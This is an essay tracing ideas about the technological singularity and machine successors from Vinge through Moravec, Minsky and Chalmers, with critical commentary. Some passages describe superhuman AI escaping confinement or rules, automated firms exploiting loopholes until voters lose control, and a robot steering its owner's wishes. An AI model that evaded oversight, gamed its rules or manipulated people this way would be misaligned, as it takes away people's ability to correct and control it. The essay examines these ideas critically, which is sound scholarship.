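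- Researchers could develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users would reasonably count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was confident partly because there were several routes, any one of which would be enough. But he also wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so all three could be late together.

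Vinge gave specific dates because a friend had teased him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the last thirty years. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That window is still open in 2026. He based his prediction on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. Counted from 1992, this gives 2002 to 2032, nearly the same as Vinge's window.

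Others at the workshop disagreed. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than biologists generally assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware would match the brain by about 2012 on the first estimate and about 2058 on the second. Vinge expected the software to take longer still, with many false starts. His window was a reasonable reading of the majority view, but the participants disagreed about something as basic as how much computing the brain does.

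Vinge also tried to explain why progress should speed up so much, which Good had taken for granted. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, as variations survive or die out. People can test ideas by imagining the results, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the one from animals to people. Since these machines could also work on creating better minds, each advance would come sooner than the last.

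He expected the event to surprise even its makers. Researchers would be adjusting some parameters in a model like all their earlier ones, which had done nothing remarkable. The posthuman era would begin within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two. His only analogy for that era was the rise of humankind.

### Whether anyone could prevent it

Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that machines cannot have minds, and computers might never match the brain, for the reason the pessimists at the workshop gave. If either was true, he predicted, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complicated for people to design without machines that could think. The period would look like a golden age, though progress would have ended.

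But he also argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

The argument works well against one country abstaining alone, but less well against an agreement among all countries. Governments have limited nuclear tests and chemical weapons, which also give cheaters an advantage, partly because they could detect much of the cheating. Vinge would need to show that nobody could detect forbidden AI research, or that groups too small for governments to notice could carry it out. His 1998 reply to critics gave a more concrete account of the danger, in which two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman intelligence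 will win for good, spy on each other with better and better technology and take very large risks in the final hours. He thought this could cause a real extinction.

Vinge was also wary when others called the singularity inevitable. In 1998 the young Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it was both good and nearly certain. Vinge was strongly tempted to agree, but remarked that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. The warning applies to his own paper too, although he was less sure than Yudkowsky that the outcome would be good. In that paper, he still thought people might influence the outcome. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which can start from something small. Those who set it off might choose better starting conditions, though it may be hard to know which nudge is right.

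### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge doubted that people could safely confine a superhuman mind. He also doubted that they could bind it with strict rules without making it less capable than their competitors' unrestricted minds. To explain why, he distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence.

Weak superhumanity means a mind of human quality that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would experience about 19,000 years in a week. Strong superhumanity means a mind that differs in quality, which speed alone would not produce. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

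He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but his best guess was that strongly superhuman minds could share thoughts at very high speed, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, which helps to keep one mind separate from another.

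The example of the dog shows that a mind can get faster without getting better, but it doesn't show that any mind could surpass people in the way people surpass dogs. People might have some general ability that dogs lack and that needs no further addition. Robin Hanson later made almost the same objection.

Vinge described a route that might have avoided a separate superhuman machine. He called it intelligence amplification, and it meant using computers and networks to make people more intelligent. He believed that it was already under way without most of its developers noticing, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. It also looked much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the human brain can already do the hardest parts.

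He listed projects for it. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a person and a computer. Artists could combine their taste with a machine's ability to generate images. Small groups could use a network to think better together than any member could alone, and the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else on the list did. Direct links to the brain were further off. Even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, he wrote, but a link through the optic nerve that carried a million bits a second would need a web of electrodes placed with great precision.

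Vinge had hoped this route would prove clearly safer, but he reported that he could not show it. Amplifying individuals would create what he called "a rather sinister elite". This is a worse form of Butler's 1865 worry that the rich would own more of the mechanical limbs, because people would now own the ability to think unequally. People have also inherited from millions of years of evolution a habit of treating competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might lack that habit and be kinder. But Vinge's hope for a kinder machine is no better supported than the fear of a dangerous one, because a mind without human aggression may also lack human sympathy unless its makers put some in.

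### People in the place of animals

Good had spoken of controlling the machine like a tool. Vinge replied that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits, robins or chimpanzees can use people. He returns to this comparison whenever he describes how people would live with the new minds. Butler had compared people to horses and dogs, which humans feed and breed because they are useful, whereas humans are mostly indifferent to rabbits and robins, which have to survive on their own.

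Vinge thought that the physical extinction of humanity might not be the most frightening possibility. A posthuman world would still have uses for automation of about human intelligence. Many such intelligences might serve as components of a larger mind, and others as controllers in other machines. Some would only process signals. Others would seem very human but would have a narrow devotion to their task that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". None of them might be made of flesh and blood, yet they could be the closest thing to human beings left.

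Vinge's scenario is bleak compared with Campbell's 1932 story, in which the last people comforted themselves that their children lived on in the machines. Human-like minds also survive in Vinge's scenario, but as parts, somewhat like the mitochondria in our cells, which were once free-living bacteria. They would inherit a human kind of intelligence without the freedom to decide how to use it.

Vinge also imagined the best case. People would become their own successors, and their memory of where they had come from would soften any injustice along the way. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Minds could live for as long as the universe allowed, but a mind that stayed the same size would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a loop of tape. To go on living, it would have to grow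 until it contained everything it was before and vastly more. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with its original self.

If that is right, even someone who lives to reach the future eventually leaves it to a kind of successor. People already accept a mild form of this. An adult of sixty has little in common with the child of six who had the same name, and nobody calls the child a victim. A posthuman would change far more than a child does and, more importantly, would have only itself to care what became of it, whereas a child usually has parents who care. Vinge concluded that the new era would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which depend on minds being separate and lasting, but that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost".

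Vinge found only a slender hope for everyone who remained merely human. He remembered hearing in the 1960s that Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He could not find the source and asked readers for help. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for *Whole Earth Review*, omits the rule.

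Vinge saw that it is hard to say what anyone gains by following the rule. People benefit from ordinary fairness because others can return a favour or an injury, but rabbits can do neither to people, and people could do neither to a superhuman mind. There may be a reason to follow the rule if every mind, however great, suspects that a greater one is watching and will treat it as it has treated those below. A mind that is sure it is at the top has no such reason. Vinge suggested that if people managed to follow the rule themselves, this would be some indication of how plausible such kindness is. The way people treat farm animals is a bad sign by that test.

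### Hanson's objection and Vinge's reply

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea critically, because conversations about it usually moved to other topics before anyone had tested it. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Good was invited but did not comment.

Hanson's own comment attacked the claim that the world after the singularity is unknowable. Vinge had compared people facing posthuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. People can, and they also have general languages and sciences of mind, computing and animal behaviour that apply to many kinds of mind. He saw no reason why any new concepts a greater mind required could not be explained to people. Nor would any one person need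 to understand everything, since groups already run systems that no single member understands. He expected the future to be hard to foresee, as it always had been, but not unknowable.

He also thought that the word did harm, because Vinge's admirers used it to silence anyone who tried to reason about what would come after the singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that if nobody can know anything about that future, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good outcome, because nobody can know which actions would make one more likely. He expected people to be able to influence what the first superintelligences valued, since people would create them.

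Hal Finney, a programmer, made a related point in the email debate that followed (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects don't understand human society, but a butterfly that flees large animals is right to flee a person carrying a net, and lice have long thrived on humans. Finney inferred that people might predict the simple parts of what posthumans do, at the level of detail that matters to people, while missing nearly everything else. But the butterfly's rule doesn't protect it from pesticides or motorways, and the posthuman behaviour that people could not foresee might likewise include something that killed them.

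Vinge retreated to claiming that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a human mind is probably a small fraction of the whole. A superhuman mind might likewise have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, with an enormous unconscious organisation beneath it, and so resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

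Vinge nevertheless kept the word "singularity" when someone on the list proposed "horizon", which recedes as one approaches it. He agreed that a person who became superhuman along the way would see only a horizon, but he thought the change might be too great for them to remain the same person. He compared it to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. One could say that the embryo had been enhanced, but that seems a strange way to describe the change.

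Hanson was satisfied with the milder claim, since he had never denied that minds might one day exist which people would struggle to imagine. He wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would accept this possibility over the next billion years. Hanson argued that Vinge's view was radical because Vinge expected such minds within decades, followed by a transformation lasting only a few years. Vinge supported this view by comparing natural selection, human thought and faster machines, which Hanson read as the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of economic growth.

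Finney replied that computers had so far done too little of the world's thinking to matter, but might matter a great deal once they did most of it. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and calculated that the economy might then double about every two years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough to count as Vinge's singularity. But even at this sceptic's rate, the economy would be 32 times larger in a decade, a greater upheaval than any in economic history.

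Yudkowsky had sketched a version that did reach infinity. If people double the speed of computers every two years, and computers as capable as people then take over the research, the next doubling also takes two years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computing power becomes infinite after four years. This is the same mathematics as von Foerster's doomsday, with chips in place of people. Hanson did not think anyone would expect a doubling to take half as long if twice as many chip researchers were hired next year. His reason, given in his first comment, was that people make the easiest improvements first, and that chip progress had stayed steady for decades instead of accelerating, despite better and better tools, because the designs became harder as the engineers became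 more capable. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He thought improvements in the quality of thought, which it ignored, would matter more than speed.

On 16 September, Hanson gave up. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about when and how fast. The complaint is fair about timing. On speed, Vinge had given an analogy and an intuition, and he added nothing firmer in the exchange. Vinge also said that a slow transition would be far safer and that he hoped for one.

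On the same day he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to do so. He put a very sudden takeoff in widely distributed systems first. His second was a future with no singularity, in which people never learn to manage complex software. He had imagined how historians of 2050 might explain such a failure and proposed a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Exponential progress in chips would then yield only slow, steady progress in what people can do with them.

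Unusually for a forecaster of the singularity, Vinge named a symptom that would distinguish the two futures. If people went on building large systems by exact, step-by-step engineering, he would bet on the mock law. If they turned to less predictable methods that were more like biology, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described as animals. Neural networks, which developers train rather than program line by line, began to take over AI research around 2012, within the period he gave. His forecast about methods was good, but it supports his forecast of a singularity only as far as he was right about what the symptom indicates.

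In 2007 Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His 1993 paper had discussed a future without a singularity in part of one section, but by 2007 he was treating it as a case that people should plan for in its own right. He hadn't abandoned the original idea. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* summarises an interview from 2008 in which Vinge still explained the singularity as the creation of minds smarter than people, and still credited von Neumann with seeing something like it first.

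## Robots as children and heirs: Moravec, Minsky and De Landa, 1988 to 1999

Hans Moravec expected much the same machines as Vinge but was far happier about them. He worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and had spent years trying to make them navigate by sight. In *Mind Children* (1988), he gave intelligent machines that name because he saw them as humanity's offspring by culture and design, not by genes. Samuel Butler had also traced a line of descent for machines, but Moravec differed on what they would inherit.

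### Culture without genes

Moravec argued that people inherit genes from their parents but also depend on a second inheritance, a growing body of culture. By culture he meant information stored outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. It changes much faster than genes do, especially since the invention of printing with movable type. Living people must still learn it and pass it on, but every year machines do more of the work of maintaining and expanding it.

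Moravec wrote that machines will eventually manage their own upkeep, reproduction and improvement. At that point, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", and culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without humans.

Moravec called this a new genetic takeover, borrowing the term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who published a theory of the origin of life under that name in 1982. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. In his theory, a growing crystal can copy flaws in its own structure, and some patterns of flaws happened to help form organic molecules that protected the clay. These molecules grew more complicated until they could copy themselves, after which they no longer needed the clay. Moravec (1989) used the phrase in the subtitle of *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*.

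Moravec used the unproven theory that life began in clay only as an example of how a new carrier of information can develop in the service of an old one and then replace it. Tyler's *Memetic Takeover* gives more familiar examples from technology. Typewriters displaced pens, though their design owed very little to pens. Between the horse and the car came the horse and cart, which was half animal and half machine. Tyler thinks intelligence has reached a similar stage, since people and computers now do much of their thinking together and the computers can't yet manage alone.

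Some biologists reply that culture can never move far from what serves the genes, because if a custom makes people leave fewer descendants, natural selection will favour those less inclined to adopt it. This is a good argument as long as culture has to pass through human brains, but Moravec was describing what happens when it no longer has to.

Machines might have little use for much of human culture, because a great deal of it is about having a human body, including cookery, medicine, love songs and most novels. They could store all of this and never use it, in which case they would inherit science and engineering but keep the rest as an archive. Moravec was not consistent about whether the machines would be heirs at all. In one sentence of *Mind Children* he described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

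Moravec also had a reason for wanting the change. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, included in Elon University's database of predictions, he said that people have Stone Age brains suited to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but now live among millions of strangers and do unnatural work, like circus animals trained to do tricks. People could change themselves, he said, or build robot children who suited the new conditions. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, made the same point by comparing an African village with Manhattan and a stone axe with a microchip. But building robots that are happy in cities does nothing for the people who are miserable there. If the problem is that people don't suit their surroundings, the obvious remedies are to change the surroundings or help the people.

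### From the retina to the brain

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec compared the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with computer programs that do the same job, to estimate when machines could take over. He chose the retina because scientists understood it better than any other large circuit in the nervous system. He gave the full calculation later, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008).

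Part of the retina detects edges and movement in about a million tiny regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina therefore does the work of

1,000,000 regions × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

which is 1,000 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The circuitry that does this weighs about 0.02 grams. A whole brain weighs about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much, so it should need about 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million. In 1994 he had used lower figures. He wrote then that a brain was worth ten thousand supercomputers, or 10 million MIPS, but he assumed 30 million for a robot of human ability.

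An error of this size changes the date less than one might expect. Moravec reckoned that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years, so if the brain needs ten times as much computing as he estimated, the forecast slips by less than seven years. The larger risk is in extrapolating from the retina to the rest of the brain. Tissue that handles memory or planning may not do the same amount of work per gram as tissue that finds edges, and the retina itself may do more than find edges and movement. The essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which gives the same estimate, calls it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

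Moravec expected robots to reach human ability in four generations of about a decade each. His 1994 forecast raises the computing power about thirtyfold each time, which is simply the old trend continued. By 2008 he had revised most of the figures upwards:

| Generation | Period (1994 forecast) | MIPS, 1994 forecast | MIPS, 2008 forecast | What the robot should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
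| First, like a reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 20,000 | Move around, find and handle everyday objects, and follow programs for simple chores |
| Second, like a mouse | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learn from success and failure, and from an owner who says "good" or "bad" |
| Third, like a monkey | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of the world, and imitate people |
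| Fourth, like a human | 2030–2040 | 30 million | 100 million | Reason about the simulation, and turn general requests into detailed plans |

Moravec illustrates the fourth generation with a robot that is told water is running in the bathtub. The robot can't see the tub, but it adds the water to its internal model of the house, works out that the tub will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap.

### Why chess was easier than picking up the pieces

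Moravec put reasoning last because researchers had been surprised to find, at the end of the 1960s, that seeing and grasping were harder for computers than reasoning. Their programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. A six-month-old baby could do much better. By 1994 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces on a real board as well as an ordinary person.

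People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. Evolution has made people superb at the old skills, which they hardly notice because everybody has them, but they are poor at the new ones and didn't know it until they could compare themselves with machines. Good had reasoned similarly in 1962, when he judged the intelligence of a small lizard to be the hardest part to build.

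The explanation accounts well for chess and calculus, but engineers can't always use it to predict which skills will be hard. Language is also recent in evolutionary terms, yet programs became fluent only long after they had mastered chess, and only with enormous amounts of computing. Some skills may also be hard to program because people perform them without thinking and can't describe them. Nobody can write down how to tie a shoelace in enough detail for a machine to follow, though a chess player can write down the rules of chess.

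### The four generations in 2026

Moravec's 1994 timetable puts 2026 in the middle of the third generation, but computers are well ahead of that schedule. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in early 2025 for about $2,000, does roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second. That is about a hundred times the 1 million MIPS he forecast for the 2020s, and it matches his later figure for a whole human brain. The comparison is rough, because the card does many similar calculations at once and one calculation is not the same as one instruction. Still, computing power was the part of the forecast he could support best, and if anything he underestimated it.

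His forecast for the robots themselves went wrong early. He had expected the first generation to spread through factories, warehouses and offices from 2000, and eventually into homes. In 2008 he counted only 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide, and the companies that had made them were struggling or had closed. By then, as the table shows, he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed for a human-level robot about threefold, but for a simple household robot twentyfold. He still hoped that the first broadly competent robots might arrive by 2010, as big as people and able to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish.

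Mobile robots are no longer rare. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. But many of them carry shelves across floors cleared for them and navigate by markers on the ground, much like the older robots that Moravec wanted to improve on. Waymo was by then selling rides in driverless cars in several American cities. These cars come closer to what he had in mind because they cope with surroundings that nobody has arranged for them, but they don't have to pick anything up. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, and planned to have a person guide it remotely through chores it did not know.

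The generations have therefore arrived out of order. Engineers already train robots by reward, by imitation and in simulation, the methods Moravec assigned to the second and third generations, but the first generation's cheap robot for ordinary chores is not yet a common product. Reasoning, which he placed last, came before it. Moravec did expect reasoning programs to improve separately while robots learned to see and move, but he didn't expect the programs to learn so much about the everyday world without robots to supply the information. Language models learned much of this from existing text, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel as they work.

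Moravec wrote in 2008 that if more computing power does not eventually give machines every human ability, people will someday find particular skills that robots still lack even when their computers match the whole brain. If his estimate of the brain's computing power is right, robots have only recently had such computers, so it is too early to conclude from their clumsiness that he was wrong. The robots may need only better hands and more practice data. If household robots are still clumsy after another twenty years of cheap and abundant computing, the objection that computing power is not enough will be much stronger.

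### A pension for the whole species

Moravec's social forecast starts with a problem about money. He expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing, while people moved into services and ended up mostly amusing one another. Today a singer earns money from factory workers and spends it on food. Robots won't pay to hear her sing, so once they run the farms and factories, money collects with the owners instead of returning to her. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with cheap goods that nobody can afford.

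Moravec thought that voters would not put up with this, and that in the United States they could fix it through Social Security, the public pension system. The government would tax the robot firms, pay the money out as pensions, and keep lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". He believed people would manage well without work, since hunter-gatherers in good country had often needed only an afternoon to find food for several days.

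Moravec expected many firms to have no human employees by about 2050. The law already lets companies own property, make contracts and die, so he saw no need for new kinds of legal person. People would control the firms in three ways. They would vote on taxes and laws, which robots could not do. They would choose what to buy, and firms that failed to interest them would go under. They would also require every firm to have the law built into its software, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional rules against robots harming people. Such firms would have no desire to cheat and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". If one went wrong anyway, the others would be programmed to stop it, by force if necessary.

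At this stage of Moravec's scenario, the machines have inherited people's skills and jobs, and the firms hold most productive property. People keep an income, the vote and the Earth. The arrangement is attractive, but several parts of it are weaker than he suggested.

Robot firms pay taxes that fund pensions, and pensioners spend the money on what the firms make. The firms therefore get back from their customers what they have already paid in tax, and each would do better to trade with other robot firms and pay no tax. Only the law prevents this, so the arrangement depends on the law being effective.

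The law, in turn, depends on voters who understand less and less of what they regulate. Moravec expected automated research to produce new robots and products faster than people could follow. He admitted that the firms might find "creative interpretations of the laws", and that people would have to adjust the rules for a while until the firms followed their spirit. But voters can only correct an interpretation they have noticed, and a firm far cleverer than its regulators might follow every rule as written and still get its way. People could then lose control gradually, even if they were never outvoted. Since 2015, writers on AI succession have paid much more attention to this kind of loss.

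Moravec made the household version of this sound pleasant. In the *Wired* interview, which Elon University quotes, he described people buying a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and finally one that explains to its owner, "because it loves you", why he should not do something he wants to do. Moravec presented each purchase as a free choice. But the owner of the last robot is taking advice about his own wishes from a product, and he may not be able to tell good advice from skilful salesmanship.

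### Beyond the reach of the voters

Moravec thought that anyone who turned himself into a robot without limits would be too dangerous to have on Earth, because built-in law would not bind him. He proposed letting people improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Those who wished to go further would give up their vote, pension, police protection and right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to set up a home in space. He suggested that voters might let one copy of the person stay behind, altered to prefer life on Earth.

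Firms would also go to space to escape high taxes and do research too large or risky for Earth. Some of their space divisions would lose their parent companies and become independent. Moravec called these machines and the former humans "Exes".

Moravec said openly that human control over the former firms would end here. The firms would still have their built-in laws, but those laws are about people and taxes and would rarely apply far from Earth. The firms would also keep redesigning themselves without instructions from voters, so the laws would gradually matter less. The former humans would never have had such laws.

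Since no outside authority could govern the Exes, Moravec expected them to govern themselves. Each would divide its mind into a detailed design that changed often and a constitution of basic principles that hardly ever changed. An Ex couldn't foresee all the effects of its own redesigns, so it would keep principles that had worked before. Exes with better constitutions would spread and others would die out, so the constitutions would evolve as genes do. He expected many constitutions to include decency, because Exes might live forever and remember billions of others, which would make a reputation for honesty very valuable.

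This is the closest Moravec came to saying that machines would inherit human values, and it suggests they would inherit rather little. Reputation gives an Ex a reason to treat other Exes fairly, because they can refuse to trade with it. It gives an Ex no such reason to treat people fairly, since they have little to trade, so it doesn't resolve Vinge's difficulty with the Meta-Golden Rule.

Moravec's account of life in space also gives reason to doubt that Earth would be safe. He wrote that an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its matter, energy and useful thoughts put to another's purposes. People who waited too long on "slow Earth" before leaving might meet the same fate, like young turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. But Earth itself would also be slow, and the tame firms defending it would develop less quickly than the Exes they had to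 keep out. In the abstract of the same essay, he expected intelligent machinery to go on "until coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought", and he made no exception there for Earth and its retired humans.

### Minsky's new brain

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected people to become machines. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) began with the limits of the human body. Medicine had raised the average lifespan from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum still seemed to be about 115. Even if doctors cured every disease, cells would keep making too many kinds of random errors for the body to correct. Minsky therefore expected people to replace their organs one after another.

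Minsky proposed adding to the brain and replacing it in parts, because a person who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge that made him who he was. Researchers would find out what each region does and design something that does it better. They might connect the additions through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. Eventually they would replace every part of the brain.

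He gave two reasons for thinking this feasible. First, a replacement for part of a brain needs only to have the same important effects on its neighbours as the original, because brain parts evolved to work without depending on most of each other's internal details. Second, a person's memories may take up surprisingly little space. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on learning and found that nobody could take in and retain more than about 2 bits a second for long. A person who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held in 1994.

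The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Landauer's figure measures only what people can show they remember of texts, pictures and sounds. Minsky granted that nobody knew how much information it takes to paint or ski, though he suspected that the same limit applied. A memory test may also miss a person's temperament and much of what his family would recognise in him. A brain has perhaps a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so it has room for far more than three billion bits.

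A brain made of faster parts would also think faster. Minsky imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours, so that half a minute would seem to them like a year and an hour like a lifetime. He dismissed philosophers who said that such minds would lack consciousness or understanding. He thought they assumed what they set out to prove, the existence of a magical spark that nobody could detect. Human thought is flexible because the brain has many ways of representing a problem and tries another when one fails. If a machine did the same, Minsky wrote, "you'd certainly think it was conscious." Observers may well think so, but their conviction would not make the machine conscious. George Eliot had already seen this difficulty in 1879, when she imagined machines that carry on debates without being conscious of them.

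Minsky thought it made little sense to discuss whether machines would replace people in terms of "us" and "them", and he recommended Moravec's phrase "mind-children". He ended by answering the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." He had given two different answers. One is that a person can survive the replacement of his brain, in which case he leaves no heir. This answer needs a theory of personal identity. The other is that robots will be our children, who are separate from us, and it needs an argument that such children are worth having.

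### Does gradual replacement preserve the person?

Moravec had described a more dramatic version of the operation in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon works down through a conscious patient's brain, one thin layer at a time. It writes a program that behaves in the same way as each layer, and the patient can switch between the two to check that they feel the same. The surgeon then removes the layer. By the end the skull is empty and the patient, still conscious, is running on a computer. Moravec held that a person is a pattern of activity, not the material that carries it. A 1986 referee's letter on the manuscript, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, suggests that he develop the chapter on this subject, "What am I?", further. The letter survives in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

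The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a clearer form in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose surgeons replace one percent of a man's brain every month with circuits that do exactly the same work. It is hard to believe that any single replacement would kill him. But if he is the same person after each month as he was before it, he must be the same person after a hundred months, because if A is the same person as B and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.

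Chalmers also gave an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose that a machine scans the man's brain without harming it and starts a copy on a computer. The man is still sitting in his chair, so the copy is plainly someone else. Suppose instead that the scan destroys the brain. The copy is the same as in the first case, and it seems odd that destroying the man's brain could turn the copy into him. So destructive copying looks like death. Yet if the gradual operation is sped up from months to minutes to seconds, it becomes hard to tell from destructive copying, so at least one of the two arguments must contain a mistake.

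If every step preserves identity, the whole series does too, so someone who rejects the gradual argument can't simply say that small changes add up. He has to say either that one particular month is fatal, which seems arbitrary, or that being the same person is a matter of degree, like being bald. If it is a matter of degree, there may be no fact about whether the man at the end is the man at the beginning, only facts about how much of him remains. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, add that this need not trouble anyone, because people have reason to care about the continuation of their memories and character, not about identity itself.

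The man's experience might also fade while his behaviour continues. Chalmers thought this unlikely, because halfway through the replacement the man would be insisting that colours looked as bright as ever when they had nearly gone, and he would be wrong despite thinking as clearly as before. Chalmers considered gradual replacement the safest form of uploading, but he did not claim to have proved that anybody would survive it.

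Even if he is right, the argument supports Minsky less than it seems to. It depends on each new part doing exactly what the old part did, whereas Minsky wanted parts that did more and a mind that ran a million times faster. Improving a brain gradually doesn't guarantee that the person survives, just as a slow education doesn't guarantee that a student keeps his old beliefs. The best option is to copy the brain faithfully first and let the resulting person decide how to change. The later changes would then be his own, but he might still end up as distant from his starting point as Vinge feared.

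In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote that she had been enjoying *Mind Children* until she came to Moravec's account of moving a mind into a computer, which struck her as a nightmare. She wanted to know how intelligent people had come to find the idea plausible, and traced it partly to the 1940s, when engineers such as Claude Shannon defined information as a matter of probabilities, independent of what a message means and what carries it. This definition was useful for designing telephone lines, but others extended it to living things and began to speak as if a pattern of information were the essential part of a person and the body a replaceable container. Hayles replied that information always exists in some physical form, and that people's bodies shape how they think.

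A defender of uploading can accept the first half of this reply, because an uploaded mind would also exist in a physical form, as a computer. A thorough copy could even include a simulated body with hormones and hunger. Hayles's argument leaves such a copy possible, but it shows that a copy of a person's memories and opinions might leave out most of what made those memories and opinions that person's. It also suggests that Minsky's compact disc is a poor estimate of what one would have to save.

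Moravec could not easily disagree, because he had spent his career finding out how much of intelligence lies in seeing and moving. He thought that AI's success with reasoning had covered only about a millionth of the problem, but he believed that engineers could reproduce the rest of the mind too.

### Are robots our children?

If uploading fails, or most people don't want it, the argument depends entirely on comparing robots to children. Moravec made the comparison most plainly to *Wired*, saying that the robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before it. He added that robots were much more likely than human children to bring their parents back from the dead.

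The comparison is partly sound. Adoptive parents are still parents even though they share no recent ancestry with their children, so a lack of human DNA does not by itself rule out machines being our children. Parents pass on language, habits and knowledge, and machines that learned from human culture would also have received these from people. Good parents also hope their children will surpass them and accept that their children will want things the parents can't foresee.

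But adults die of old age whether or not they have children, and their children keep up a population of people much like those who died. If machines displace humanity, the human line ends, and the losers include all the human children who would otherwise have been born. Campbell's last two survivors had to choose between robot children and no children when they called their machines "the children of men", but that was not the choice Moravec offered.

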